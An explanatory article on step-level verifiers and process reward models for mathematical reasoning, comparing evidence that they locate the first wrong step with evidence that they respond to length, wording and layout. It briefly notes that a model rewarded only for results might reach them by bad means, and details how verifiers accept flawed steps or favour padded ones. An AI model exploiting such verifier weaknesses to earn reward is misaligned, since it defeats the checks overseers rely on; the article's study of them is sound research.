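# Do step-level verifiers locate the actual error or respond to surface style?

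## What step-level verifiers are and three accounts of what they respond to

A step-level verifier is a model that judges reasoning one step at a time. Large language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, and the verifier marks each step as right or wrong, with a number or in words. Developers use the marks to choose among candidate solutions, to guide a search before a solution is complete, and to reward the model that writes the solutions during training. For all these uses, it matters whether a low mark falls on the step that is actually wrong, and researchers disagree about how often it does.

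Take a small problem. A shop has 8 boxes of 12 pens, sells 15 pens and divides the rest equally among 3 shelves. How many pens go on each shelf? A correct chain of reasoning has three steps:

1. 8 boxes of 12 pens make 96 pens.
2. That leaves 81 pens.
3. 81 divided by 3 is 27, so each shelf gets 27 pens.

A wrong chain opens with the same 96, continues with "That leaves 84 pens", and then correctly divides to get 28 pens per shelf. Its only mistake is one digit, since 84 should be 81. The chain would be a correct solution if the shop had sold 12 pens instead of 15.

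### Origins

The practice of grading steps grew out of research on how to train models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer, with process supervision, which checks the steps. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems like the one about pens. For each kind of supervision, they trained a reward model, which scores solutions, to predict the word "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. The outcome model learned from labels recording whether the finished solution reached the right answer, while the process model learned from human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct.

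The outcome and process reward models led to similar final-answer error rates, 14.8% and 14.1%, when they helped to pick among 96 sampled solutions. Both also reduced the share of right-answer solutions that contained a flawed step, from 11.4% under majority voting to 4.4% with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model, though the authors warn that these last figures are noisy.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and a harder benchmark of competition problems called MATH. They paid people to label steps and released the result as PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of the labelled solutions were wrong ones that the current verifier had rated highly, because it had the most to learn from those. They tested the verifier by best-of-N selection, which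 samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest score. With 1,860 samples per problem, the process-supervised model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, ahead of both the outcome-supervised model and majority voting. They also saw a safety benefit, because process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse, while a model rewarded only for its result might reach it by bad means.

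Best-of-N selection checks only final answers, so a verifier scores well whenever it ranks solutions with correct answers higher, whatever the basis for its ranking. The examples that Lightman and colleagues printed are mixed. Their verifier caught a solution that applied the difference-of-squares formula to an expression that was not a difference of squares. But it passed a probability solution that made the plausible claim that five colours give five ways to swap a ball of the same colour, when the true count is ten.

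### From text to step scores

Step-level verification requires dividing a solution into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines, which is a common convention. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) places the splits using the writing model's own confidence. When line breaks set the boundaries, the unit being judged depends on layout as well as content, so the same reasoning can be split into three steps or six.

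A process reward model (PRM) gives each step a numerical score meant to reflect whether the reasoning is correct so far. Most PRMs are adapted language models. A language model assigns a weight, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the design that *ContextPRM* (2025) describes, the PRM reads the question and the steps up to the end of step $t$, and only two logits at that position count: $\ell_+$ for a token that stands for "correct" and $\ell_-$ for one that stands for "incorrect". The score is the share of the first in the two together:

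$$r_t = \frac{\exp(\ell_+)}{\exp(\ell_+) + \exp(\ell_-)}$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, so equal logits give 0.5. If the logits after "That leaves 84 pens" are 0 for "correct" and 1.4 for "incorrect", the score is 1/(1 + 4.06), or about 0.20. Training raises the logit that agrees with the step's label and lowers the other. Some PRMs, including those of Zhang and colleagues, replace the two tokens with a small added layer that outputs the score directly.

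The score at each position depends on the prefix, which is the question and all steps up to that point. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that a PRM built on an ordinary left-to-right language model therefore scores step $t$ without access to any later step. It scores "That leaves 84 pens" before the 28 appears. When it scores the third step, its input includes the whole chain.

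A critique model is a language model that reads a solution and states in words which step is wrong and why. For the wrong chain, a good critique would be "Step 2 is wrong, because 96 minus 15 is 81." *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, describes such verbal feedback as more expressive and easier to interpret than a number, though some training algorithms cannot use it without further processing. Unlike an ordinary PRM, a critique model usually receives the complete solution, so it can see the final answer when it judges step 2. It can also write out its own subtraction before giving a verdict, whereas the PRM has to judge the step in a single pass.

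Some verifiers fall between the two. *PRO-Step* (2026), like the earlier GenPRM, writes a short rationale for each step before labeling it. The literature calls these verifiers generative PRMs, but uses the term inconsistently. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) applies it to a model that only predicts a special "no error" token and writes no rationale.

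### The first error

The first error is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from the question and the steps before it. In the wrong chain, it is step 2. Error localization means identifying the first error, not just judging the solution wrong.

The first error is singled out because the correctness of later steps can be ambiguous. Step 3 of the wrong chain says, "84 divided by 3 is 28, so each shelf gets 28 pens." The division is correct and the conclusion follows from step 2, but the conclusion is false because each shelf gets 27. A careful grader could mark the step right or wrong. For this reason, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls the correctness of individual steps after an error "ill-defined" and labels prefixes instead. A prefix is wrong if it contains an error anywhere, so once one prefix is wrong, every longer one is too.

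Research groups treat the steps after the first error differently. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", either a step with incorrect information or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution, and labelled that step and all later ones as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling each solution at the first bad step, and Zhang and colleagues deleted the steps after it from their training data. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reduces the label to a single number, the position of the first error. If there is no error, the label is the number of steps plus one. The wrong pens chain is therefore labelled 2 and the right one 4.

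These conventions affect how to interpret a verifier's scores. If a PRM was trained without labels on steps after an error, it has no trained target for the 28 in step 3, and its score there is an extrapolation. A high score on step 3 is therefore not evidence that the model missed the mistake. Tests of localization, such as the benchmark ProcessBench, find the first step whose score falls below a threshold and compare it with the step that people marked as the error.

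### Where step labels come from

Developers get step labels from four sources. The oldest is human labellers, who read and judge each step. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark a step as negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, or if it contained a computation that was not easy to verify. *VersaPRM* (2025) similarly counts a step as bad if it takes extensive effort to check. A PRM that learned such labels perfectly would mark down some correct steps.

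Rollouts replace the human judge with repeated sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had a language model complete each solution eight times from a given step and counted how often the completions reached the known answer. The soft label is the fraction that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. If two of eight completions from the wrong step "That leaves 84 pens" still reached the correct answer, 27, the soft label would be 0.25, but the hard label would be 1, which would mark the step as correct in the training data.

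A language model can also supply the labels by judging each step. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to judge the steps in 860,000 solutions.

Symbolic checking uses software that applies formal rules to judge correctness. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) takes its labels from Z3, an automated logic solver, and Isabelle, a proof assistant. This requires problems and solutions written in a formal language.

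The meaning of a PRM's score depends on the source of its training labels. A PRM trained on human labels estimates whether the reasoning so far is free of error, while one trained on rollouts estimates the chance that the solution will end at the right answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that the second kind is really a value model and should not be confused with the first.

### From step scores to one score

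Best-of-N selection needs a single score for each solution. The aggregation rule supplies it, usually as the minimum of the step scores, the last of them or their mean. Suppose a PRM gave the two pens chains these invented scores:

| Chain | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Minimum | Last | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (96, 81, 27) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wrong (96, 84, 28) | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

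The PRM has found the error, and all three rules rank the right chain higher, though the last score does so only narrowly. The mean ranks them correctly here only because the chain is short. In a chain of ten steps, nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0.20 average 0.875, which beats a fully correct chain with 0.85 at every step. The minimum would still rank the correct chain higher. So even when a verifier locates an error, that information can be lost when the step scores are combined.

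A fourth rule multiplies the scores. Lightman and colleagues preferred it because the product can be read as the probability that every step is correct, although the minimum did almost as well in their test (77.6% against 78.2%). They noted that the product slightly penalizes solutions with more steps. Three scores of 0.95 multiply to 0.86 and ten multiply to 0.60, even though every step has the same score. Lower scores for long solutions may therefore come from the multiplication rather than the model.

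The best rule for combining step scores depends on how the training labels were made. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, since the last score is a forecast based on the whole solution, while the minimum and the product suited PRMs trained on labels from people or a judging model. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses the last score for one family of open PRMs, Skywork, and the minimum for another, Qwen. Some work uses the mean, such as *TrajSelector* (2025).

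When a wrong step or a wrong solution gets through, the result is a false acceptance. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, show why this does more damage in best-of-N selection than the rejection of good work. Let a fraction $p$ of the sampled solutions be right, and let a pass-or-fail verifier accept all of those along with a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. As N grows, the chance that the selected solution is right levels off at

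$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With half the samples right and 30% of the wrong ones accepted, the limit is 77%, however many samples are drawn. A verifier that rejects some right solutions but accepts no wrong ones has no such limit and only needs more samples. What counts as wrong depends on the purpose. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters.

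### Three accounts

On the most favourable account, verifiers find the wrong step because they have learned something about which steps follow from earlier ones, so the score drops where the reasoning goes wrong. An early finding by Uesato and colleagues supports this account. Their outcome-supervised model was trained only on final answers, yet its step predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. They suspected that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer internally, and they cautioned that this may be specific to mathematics. If the account is right, a verifier reading the incorrect pens chain should give the step with the 96 a high score and "That leaves 84 pens" a much lower one. The score should still drop if the wording changes, but not if 84 is replaced with 81.

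A rival account is that verifiers respond to surface features, which are properties of the text, such as length, confident wording, layout and number of steps, that can change while its correctness stays the same. Tiwari and colleagues describe current PRMs as "fluency detectors". *CoLD* (2025) attributes part of the step score to length alone and tries to subtract that part. Agrawal and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training data, because 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct and a model can therefore do well by approving whatever looks like a normal step. "That leaves 84 pens" looks as normal as "That leaves 81 pens", so on this account the two should score about the same, and padding the sentence or adding a hedge should change the score more than correcting the number does.

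The remaining account has two versions, and in both the verifier compares the text with something other than the truth of each step. In the first, it checks whether the steps are consistent with each other. The number 15 occurs only in the question, and nothing in the wrong chain conflicts with 84, so every step should score well. If someone changed only the final line to read 27, that line would score low, because 84 divided by 3 is not 27. In the second version, the verifier compares the text with the answer it predicts and gives a low score to whatever differs. The 84 would score well and the 28 would score low, but changing the last number to 27 would raise its score. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work that found PRMs relying on shallow consistency cues, and Zhang and colleagues found that several PRMs often gave their lowest score to the final-answer step.

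| What the verifier responds to | "That leaves 84 pens" | "28 pens" | The same chain with 27 written at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong step | Low | No firm prediction | Step 2 still low |
| Surface features | High | High | High throughout |
| Internal consistency | High | High | Last step low |
| The expected answer | High | Low | High throughout |

A single verifier may respond to more than one of these things, and the predictions are less distinct for some PRMs than the table suggests. A PRM trained on rollouts may give the 84 a low score because solutions that contain it seldom end at 27, and that score would look the same as if the PRM had found the error. The unaltered wrong chain also cannot be used to distinguish a verifier that responds to surface features from one that responds to internal consistency, since both would approve every line. Telling them apart requires altered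 copies of the chain, with one thing changed at a time.

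## The case that verifiers locate the wrong step

The strongest evidence that verifiers find errors comes from comparing them with human experts. Mathematicians have marked the first error in thousands of solutions written by language models, and the best verifiers now pick the same step about four times in five. This agreement is hard to explain if verifiers mainly respond to style or a wrong final answer, because a wrong answer does not show where the reasoning failed and style has no obvious link to the location of the error.

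### How ProcessBench works

Most of this evidence comes from one benchmark, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Experts checked 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which go up to Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. These models use line breaks very differently, so the team removed all the breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide every solution into paragraphs. This made step boundaries more uniform than in raw model output, which removed one layout cue.

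The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult a reference solution. Three of them looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth annotator and then a fifth until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed.

One problem is to find the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its third paragraph then makes a sign error, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and the solution continues with 28° when the answer is 152. A verifier gets credit only for identifying the third paragraph.

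The team chose solutions so that half had the right final answer, but many of those turned out to contain errors:

| Subset | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Wrong solutions with the right final answer | Average steps in wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 193 | 207 | 7 | 5.3 |
| MATH | 406 | 594 | 94 | 6.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 339 | 661 | 161 | 8.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 241 | 759 | 259 | 8.6 |

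Of the 2,221 wrong solutions, 521 (23%) end with the right answer. A verifier that only compared the final answer with its own would miss all of them.

The score combines two accuracies. Let $a_w$ be the share of wrong solutions for which the verifier names exactly the marked step, and $a_r$ the share of right solutions for which it reports no error. The score is their harmonic mean, called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_w\,a_r}{a_w + a_r}$$

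F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors a verifier finds and the share of correct solutions it accepts. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a verifier cannot score well by approving everything or by objecting to everything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every correct GSM8K solution but found only 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found 44.4% of the errors but accepted only 6.2% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 10.9. The headline score is the average F1 over the four subsets.

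### Scores since 2024

The first results favoured prompted language models over PRMs. Math-Shepherd, the PRM trained on rollout labels, scored 31.5. Skywork-PRM-7B, the best PRM released by other groups, scored 42.1. It did reasonably well on GSM8K but accepted only 31.9% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, so many of the solutions it flagged there were sound. Zheng and colleagues also trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, which scored 56.5. They suggested that rollout labels did worse partly because they mark some flawed steps as correct and depend on the model that completes the solutions.

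Among the prompted models, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, which also reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9. On Omni-MATH, the hardest subset for most models, o1-mini still identified the marked step in 74.8% of the wrong solutions and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones.

PRMs improved sharply at the start of 2025 and have changed little since. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 78.3. Its scores range from 87.3 on GSM8K to 71.1 on Omni-MATH, according to a comparison published more than a year later in Nikulkov's *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new PRM beat a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on the MATH subset, but the Qwen model still had the best overall result. In *GPRM* (2026), Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained two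 generative PRMs that read later steps as well as earlier ones. The larger one scored 75.8 with 14 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

Verifiers trained only on final answers are still much worse at locating errors. Nikulkov trained a reward model to predict, at every token, its eventual score for the whole solution. It reached 44.9, the best result in that comparison among models trained without step labels.

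For prompted reasoning models after o1-mini, the most detailed figures come from Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*. They sampled eight verdicts per solution and took the most common one. Their published F1 can't be compared with the others because it uses a different formula, built from precision and recall on right solutions. But they also report accuracy and recall for each subset, and the ProcessBench score can be calculated from these. It is about 86 for gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-0528. The same calculation gives Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B about 80, close to its usual 78.3.

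| Verifier | Type | Year | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, rollout labels | 2024 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 2024 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 2024 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 2025 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | Generative PRM | 2025 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Generative PRM | 2026 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 2024 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted, reasoning | 2024 | 71.5 |
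| o1-mini | Prompted, reasoning | 2024 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted, reasoning | 2025 | about 86 |

Papers on new PRMs rarely test current frontier models. The best prompted model in Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' 2026 table is still o1-mini. Today's strongest models are far better at mathematics, so prompting can probably now achieve a score above 88.

### How close the scores are to the ceiling

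A perfect score would require agreement with every human label, but the human annotators often disagreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues report that the first three annotators all named the same step for 47.8% of the wrong Omni-MATH solutions. Another 25.6% needed a fourth annotator and 26.6% a fifth. On average, 100 of these solutions took 379 annotations, of which 300 matched the final label, so a single expert would score roughly 79%.

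Across all the wrong solutions, 82% of annotations matched the final label. For correct solutions, the match rate ranged from 98% on GSM8K to 92% on Omni-MATH. Under the ProcessBench formula, these rates give a typical annotator an F1 of 88 or 89, about the same as o1-mini's.

The estimate overstates the experts' accuracy. Their own votes determined the labels, they had reference solutions, and the benchmark excludes the solutions they disagreed on most. A model can also score above it, since a majority label is more reliable than one person's. But when one of the best verifiers disagrees with a label, that is no longer good evidence that the verifier is wrong. Zheng and colleagues themselves warn that some labels may be wrong, particularly on the Olympiad-level problems.

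The remaining misses are mostly errors of place. The following shares come from the same figures in Wu and colleagues, pooled over the four subsets:

| Verifier | Wrong solutions flagged | Named step within one of the label | Exact step named | Right solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 91% | 82% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 91% | 80% | 69% | 92% |

When gpt-oss-120b picks a step within one of the labeled error, it picks the exact step nine times in ten. A verifier that detected only the rough area of the error would be off by one step much more often.

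Some near misses happen because an error starts in one step and becomes visible in another. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a method that searches separately for where an error shows and where it began. On wrong solutions in the GSM8K subset, one underlying model's accuracy was 46% when it checked the whole solution at once and 68% with this method. Another model, already at 81%, did not improve. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found a related problem in PRMs that have no access to later steps. Such a PRM misplaced the first error in 37.6% of their cases, and adding the later steps cut this to 15.7%. They attribute most of the gain to detours that look like mistakes until a later step uses them.

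### Harder solutions and other subjects

The solutions in ProcessBench come from 2024 models that did not reason at length, and Wu and colleagues argue that the errors in them are comparatively elementary. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, OPV-Bench, has about 2,200 solutions sampled from stronger models. gpt-oss-120b gave exactly the right verdict and step on 84.7% of solutions in ProcessBench but only 57.9% in OPV-Bench.

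Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, went further. They took 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions, most of them to open-ended questions. Experts then spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The scoring formula is that of ProcessBench, but the results are very different:

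| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 86 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The weak verifiers failed by approving nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues read one mid-ranking verifier's outputs closely and found that it accepted claims that were not fully supported. In one case, the solution proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The verifier accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

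Part of the drop may come from a stricter standard, since Hard2Verify requires each step to be justified as well as true. Pandit and colleagues describe scores below 50 as worse than random guessing, which is too harsh. They assume a guesser would handle half of the wrong solutions correctly, but the solutions average nine steps, so a guesser would name the right step less than half the time. Even so, the fall from 78.3 to 37.3 limits what we can conclude about the Qwen PRM from its ProcessBench score. Alibaba's Qwen team built both the PRM and ProcessBench, and eight of the twelve models that wrote the benchmark's solutions were Qwen models. The PRM may have been good at finding errors in a familiar kind of text.

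Two older benchmarks use the same idea on easier material. MR-GSM8K has human labels for the steps of model-written GSM8K solutions, and MR-Ben extends this to MATH and to MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. VisualProcessBench covers problems with images. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that it has 2,866 solutions and 26,950 human step labels. Because VisualProcessBench labels every step as correct, incorrect or neutral, it can test whether a verifier recognizes later errors as well as the first.

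AgentErrorBench is the best test of whether the skill carries over from mathematics. It contains records of AI agents doing household tasks, shopping online and answering general research questions, and the task is to find the earliest wrong step in each record. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues applied their PRMs to it without further training on agent tasks. The larger one found the earliest wrong step in 54.0% of cases. GPT-4.1 scored 28.0% when prompted directly and 45.0% inside AgentDebug, a system designed for this purpose. So training on mathematical errors seems to help with other kinds of task.

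That result would be more convincing alongside a baseline that uses only a step's position, because position can be very informative in agent data. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time across three other groups of failed agent runs. The labels put the failure where the agent gave up, which was usually at the end. Their audit did not include AgentErrorBench, and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues did not include a last-step baseline in their comparison.

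General reasoning models also locate errors outside mathematics, though less well than they judge individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on correctly judged 81.6% of tool-using agents' steps, but its accuracy in locating the first error was 65.8%.

### What a verifier can score without finding the error

The main objection to all these scores is that a verifier can score partly by guessing. If it can detect that a solution is wrong but not where, it can still guess which step contains the error from the step's position in the solution.

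First errors cluster at certain steps. A large share fall in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps on the two harder subsets. First errors also cluster outside mathematics, around steps 2 and 3 in *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings.

Naagarajan and Streif tested how often rules that never read the text could locate the error in ProcessBench's 2,221 wrong solutions. They chose each rule on half of the data and scored it on the other half. One rule always picks the same step number, and the other picks the step that is most often wrong in solutions of that length. The better of the two was right on 28% of GSM8K solutions, 26% of MATH, 22% of OlympiadBench and 24% of Omni-MATH. The best fixed step was the second on every subset except OlympiadBench, where it was the third.

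Suppose, then, that a verifier always knows whether a solution is wrong and names the right step a quarter of the time. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

or 40 on the scale used above. This verifier has no idea where any error is, yet it beats Math-Shepherd and comes close to Skywork-PRM-7B. If it knew only whether the final answer was right, it would miss the 23% of wrong solutions that reach the right answer. It would then name the marked step in about 19% of wrong solutions, and its score would fall to about 32.

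Scores in this range are therefore weak evidence of localization. Nikulkov's model got 34.8 on OlympiadBench and 28.3 on Omni-MATH, lower than a model would get by giving perfect verdicts and guessing where the error is. The model isn't necessarily guessing, since its verdicts are far from perfect, but these scores alone are not enough to establish that it finds errors on those problems.

Tuning the cutoff for a PRM's step scores can give it another small advantage. Raising the cutoff can only move the named step earlier or leave it where it is, so tuning can fit the PRM to the usual position of errors as well as to the usual range of its scores. Zheng and colleagues chose the Skywork cutoff on the GSM8K subset, which is part of the test. Choosing the best cutoff for each subset raised the average for Skywork-PRM-7B from 42.1 to about 44. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*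 avoids the problem by fixing the cutoff at 0.5 for its own model. So far, the effect looks too small to matter for the top scores.

Crude textual cues do not help much either. Naagarajan and Streif tested a method that looks for words suggesting an error or a retry, repetition of the previous step, and drift away from the task. It identified the right step in 17% to 22% of wrong solutions and did not beat the best position rule on any subset. When they prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, to find the first error, it was right on 52% of GSM8K solutions and 32% to 38% of those in the other subsets. The steps it picked were near the middle of the solution on average, so it was not just picking early ones. But it beat the best position rule by only about nine points on Omni-MATH.

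A trained verifier could rely on subtler cues than these, such as a phrase that models tend to use just before they make a mistake. If such a cue appeared in the wrong step, the verifier would get full credit on ProcessBench for responding to it. Ruling this out requires matched copies of a solution, or injected errors like those in the benchmark PRMBench.

Checking the final answer explains little of the best results. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that gpt-oss-120b missed only about 15 of the 2,221 solutions with errors. Even if all 15 were among the 521 that reach the right answer, it flagged 97% of that group. Giving it the reference solution did not help, as its exact accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.3%. The case is weaker for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which missed about 200 solutions with errors. If all of those reached the right answer, it flagged only about 60% of the 521.

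It is possible to estimate how much of the top scores comes from guessing. Assume that a verifier truly locates a share $k$ of the errors in wrong solutions and, for every other solution it flags, guesses from position and is right 24% of the time. If it flags a share $d$ and names the exact step in a share $e$, then

$$e = k + 0.24\,(d - k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{e - 0.24\,d}{0.76}$$

For gpt-oss-120b, with $d$ = 0.99 and $e$ = 0.82, $k$ is about 0.76. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, with $d$ = 0.91 and $e$ = 0.69, $k$ is about 0.62. Removing the lucky guesses lowers F1 by about three points for gpt-oss-120b and about five for the PRM. Position and a good overall verdict could explain nearly all of a score of 40, but very little of the gap between 40 and the high 80s.

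## The case that verifiers respond to length, wording and layout

A verifier can agree with expert labels most of the time partly because it responds to style. Style and correctness are hard to separate in natural solutions, since a model that has made an error may also write shorter or vaguer steps. To separate them, researchers change a solution's style without changing its mathematics and check whether the score changes. They have varied the length, wording, number and order of steps, and how confident the steps sound. The results on length conflict the most.

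### Padded steps

*CoLD* reports that PRMs prefer longer steps. Its team took solutions to problems from MATH500, a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH, and GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems. They wrote some steps out twice and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 reword others at greater length, with instructions to preserve the meaning and any mistakes. In one example, which converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, rewording takes two steps from 35 words to 65, counting each formula as one word. The team checked 300 pairs by hand and judged that 95.3% had kept their meaning.

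When the same PRM scored both versions, the longer steps tended to score higher. The paper plots scores against lengths rather than giving an average change, so a second experiment, on best-of-N selection, makes the size of the effect easier to judge. For each problem, the PRM chose among eight original solutions and a padded copy of each. The team scored each solution by its lowest step score. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct's solutions to the MATH500 problems, a PRM trained on PRM800K chose a correct answer 44.8% of the time, and its choices averaged 556 tokens. After the team corrected for length, accuracy rose to 49.2% and the average length fell to 313 tokens.

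The correction subtracts what length alone would predict:

$$r^* = r\,b - c\,b - \alpha\,\ell$$

Here $r$ is the PRM's score, $b$ is the output of a small second model trained to track length, $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the step, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two corrections. In the full version, the team also retrains the PRM with a penalty on any correlation between its scores and step length. A lighter version leaves the PRM as it is, so the team could apply it to PRMs from other groups:

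| PRM (Llama-3-70B solutions, MATH500) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLD's own, trained on PRM800K | 44.8% | 48.0% | 556 | 370 |
| Math-Shepherd | 46.4% | 47.2% | 459 | 332 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 45.0% | 49.0% | 595 | 331 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 49.0% | 50.6% | 547 | 282 |

The fall in length is better evidence of a length preference than a rise in accuracy would be. A padded copy reaches the same answer as its original, so choosing the copy doesn't lower accuracy, and a PRM unaffected by length would choose copies about half the time. Accuracy can rise only if the corrected PRM switches to a solution with different mathematics.

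Those gains are less consistent. With the full correction, accuracy on MATH500 rose by 4.4 points for solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but by 1.0 for those from MuggleMath-13B and 0.2 for those from MetaMath-Mistral-7B. With a newer model, Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose by 5.2 points. A plain length penalty shortened the chosen Llama solutions from 556 tokens to 495 and left accuracy at 44.8%, so length itself was not causing many wrong choices. The learned correction must also be responding to something else. The CoLD team acknowledges that some information about meaning may leak into the second model, in which case part of the gain would have little to do with length.

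Tiwari and colleagues found that padding had almost no effect. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench and recorded how two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, changed their scores for the whole solution. Longer wording lowered the average score by 0.01 for Qwen and 0.03 for Skywork. Shorter wording lowered it by 0.01 for Qwen and 0.04 for Skywork. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, they called PRMs "generally robust" to superficial edits, in contrast to other reward models.

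### Why the two results on padding differ

The choice of PRMs cannot fully explain the conflict, because both groups tested a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In CoLD's experiment, its choices were the longest of the four PRMs', while in the other experiment, padding hardly changed its score.

The amount of padding does not look like the answer either. One of the examples that Tiwari and colleagues print expands a step from 11 words to 31:

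- **Original:** "Divide both sides by 4 to isolate x", followed by the result x = 3.
- **Padded:** the same division, now introduced by a clause about solving for the variable and followed by a sentence on how the fraction simplifies.

That is heavier padding than in CoLD's reworded example, which less than doubles the text.

A more promising explanation is that scores in Tiwari and colleagues' padding test had little room to rise. They report that another edit, which changed the numbers in the question, lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 on average. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the unedited solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. If the padding test used similar solutions, most of them were already near the top of the scale, and padding could not have raised their scores much. In CoLD, by contrast, the PRM chose a wrong answer more than half the time, so many of the solutions it ranked probably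 had middling scores.

Best-of-N selection also magnifies small score differences. If an original solution scores 0.981 and its padded copy scores 0.983, the PRM picks the copy every time, though the 0.002 difference would disappear in an average rounded to two decimals. This can explain how the PRM could pick long solutions even when average scores barely change. It doesn't explain why the PRM favors longer solutions over shorter ones, since the averages in the second experiment fell slightly.

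Two differences in method may widen the gap further. CoLD's plot pools the scores of individual steps, whereas Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum score for Qwen and the last score for Skywork. Padding could raise most of the step scores in a solution without changing the lowest one. Tiwari and colleagues also inspected pairs by hand when the score had changed by more than 0.5, and removed those with a confounding factor. This check is reasonable, but it can remove only large changes.

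Together, the results suggest that length shifts a PRM's scores modestly, mostly for steps with middling scores. Neither group tested this directly. A direct test would pad steps that initially score low, middling and high, then compare how much their scores change.

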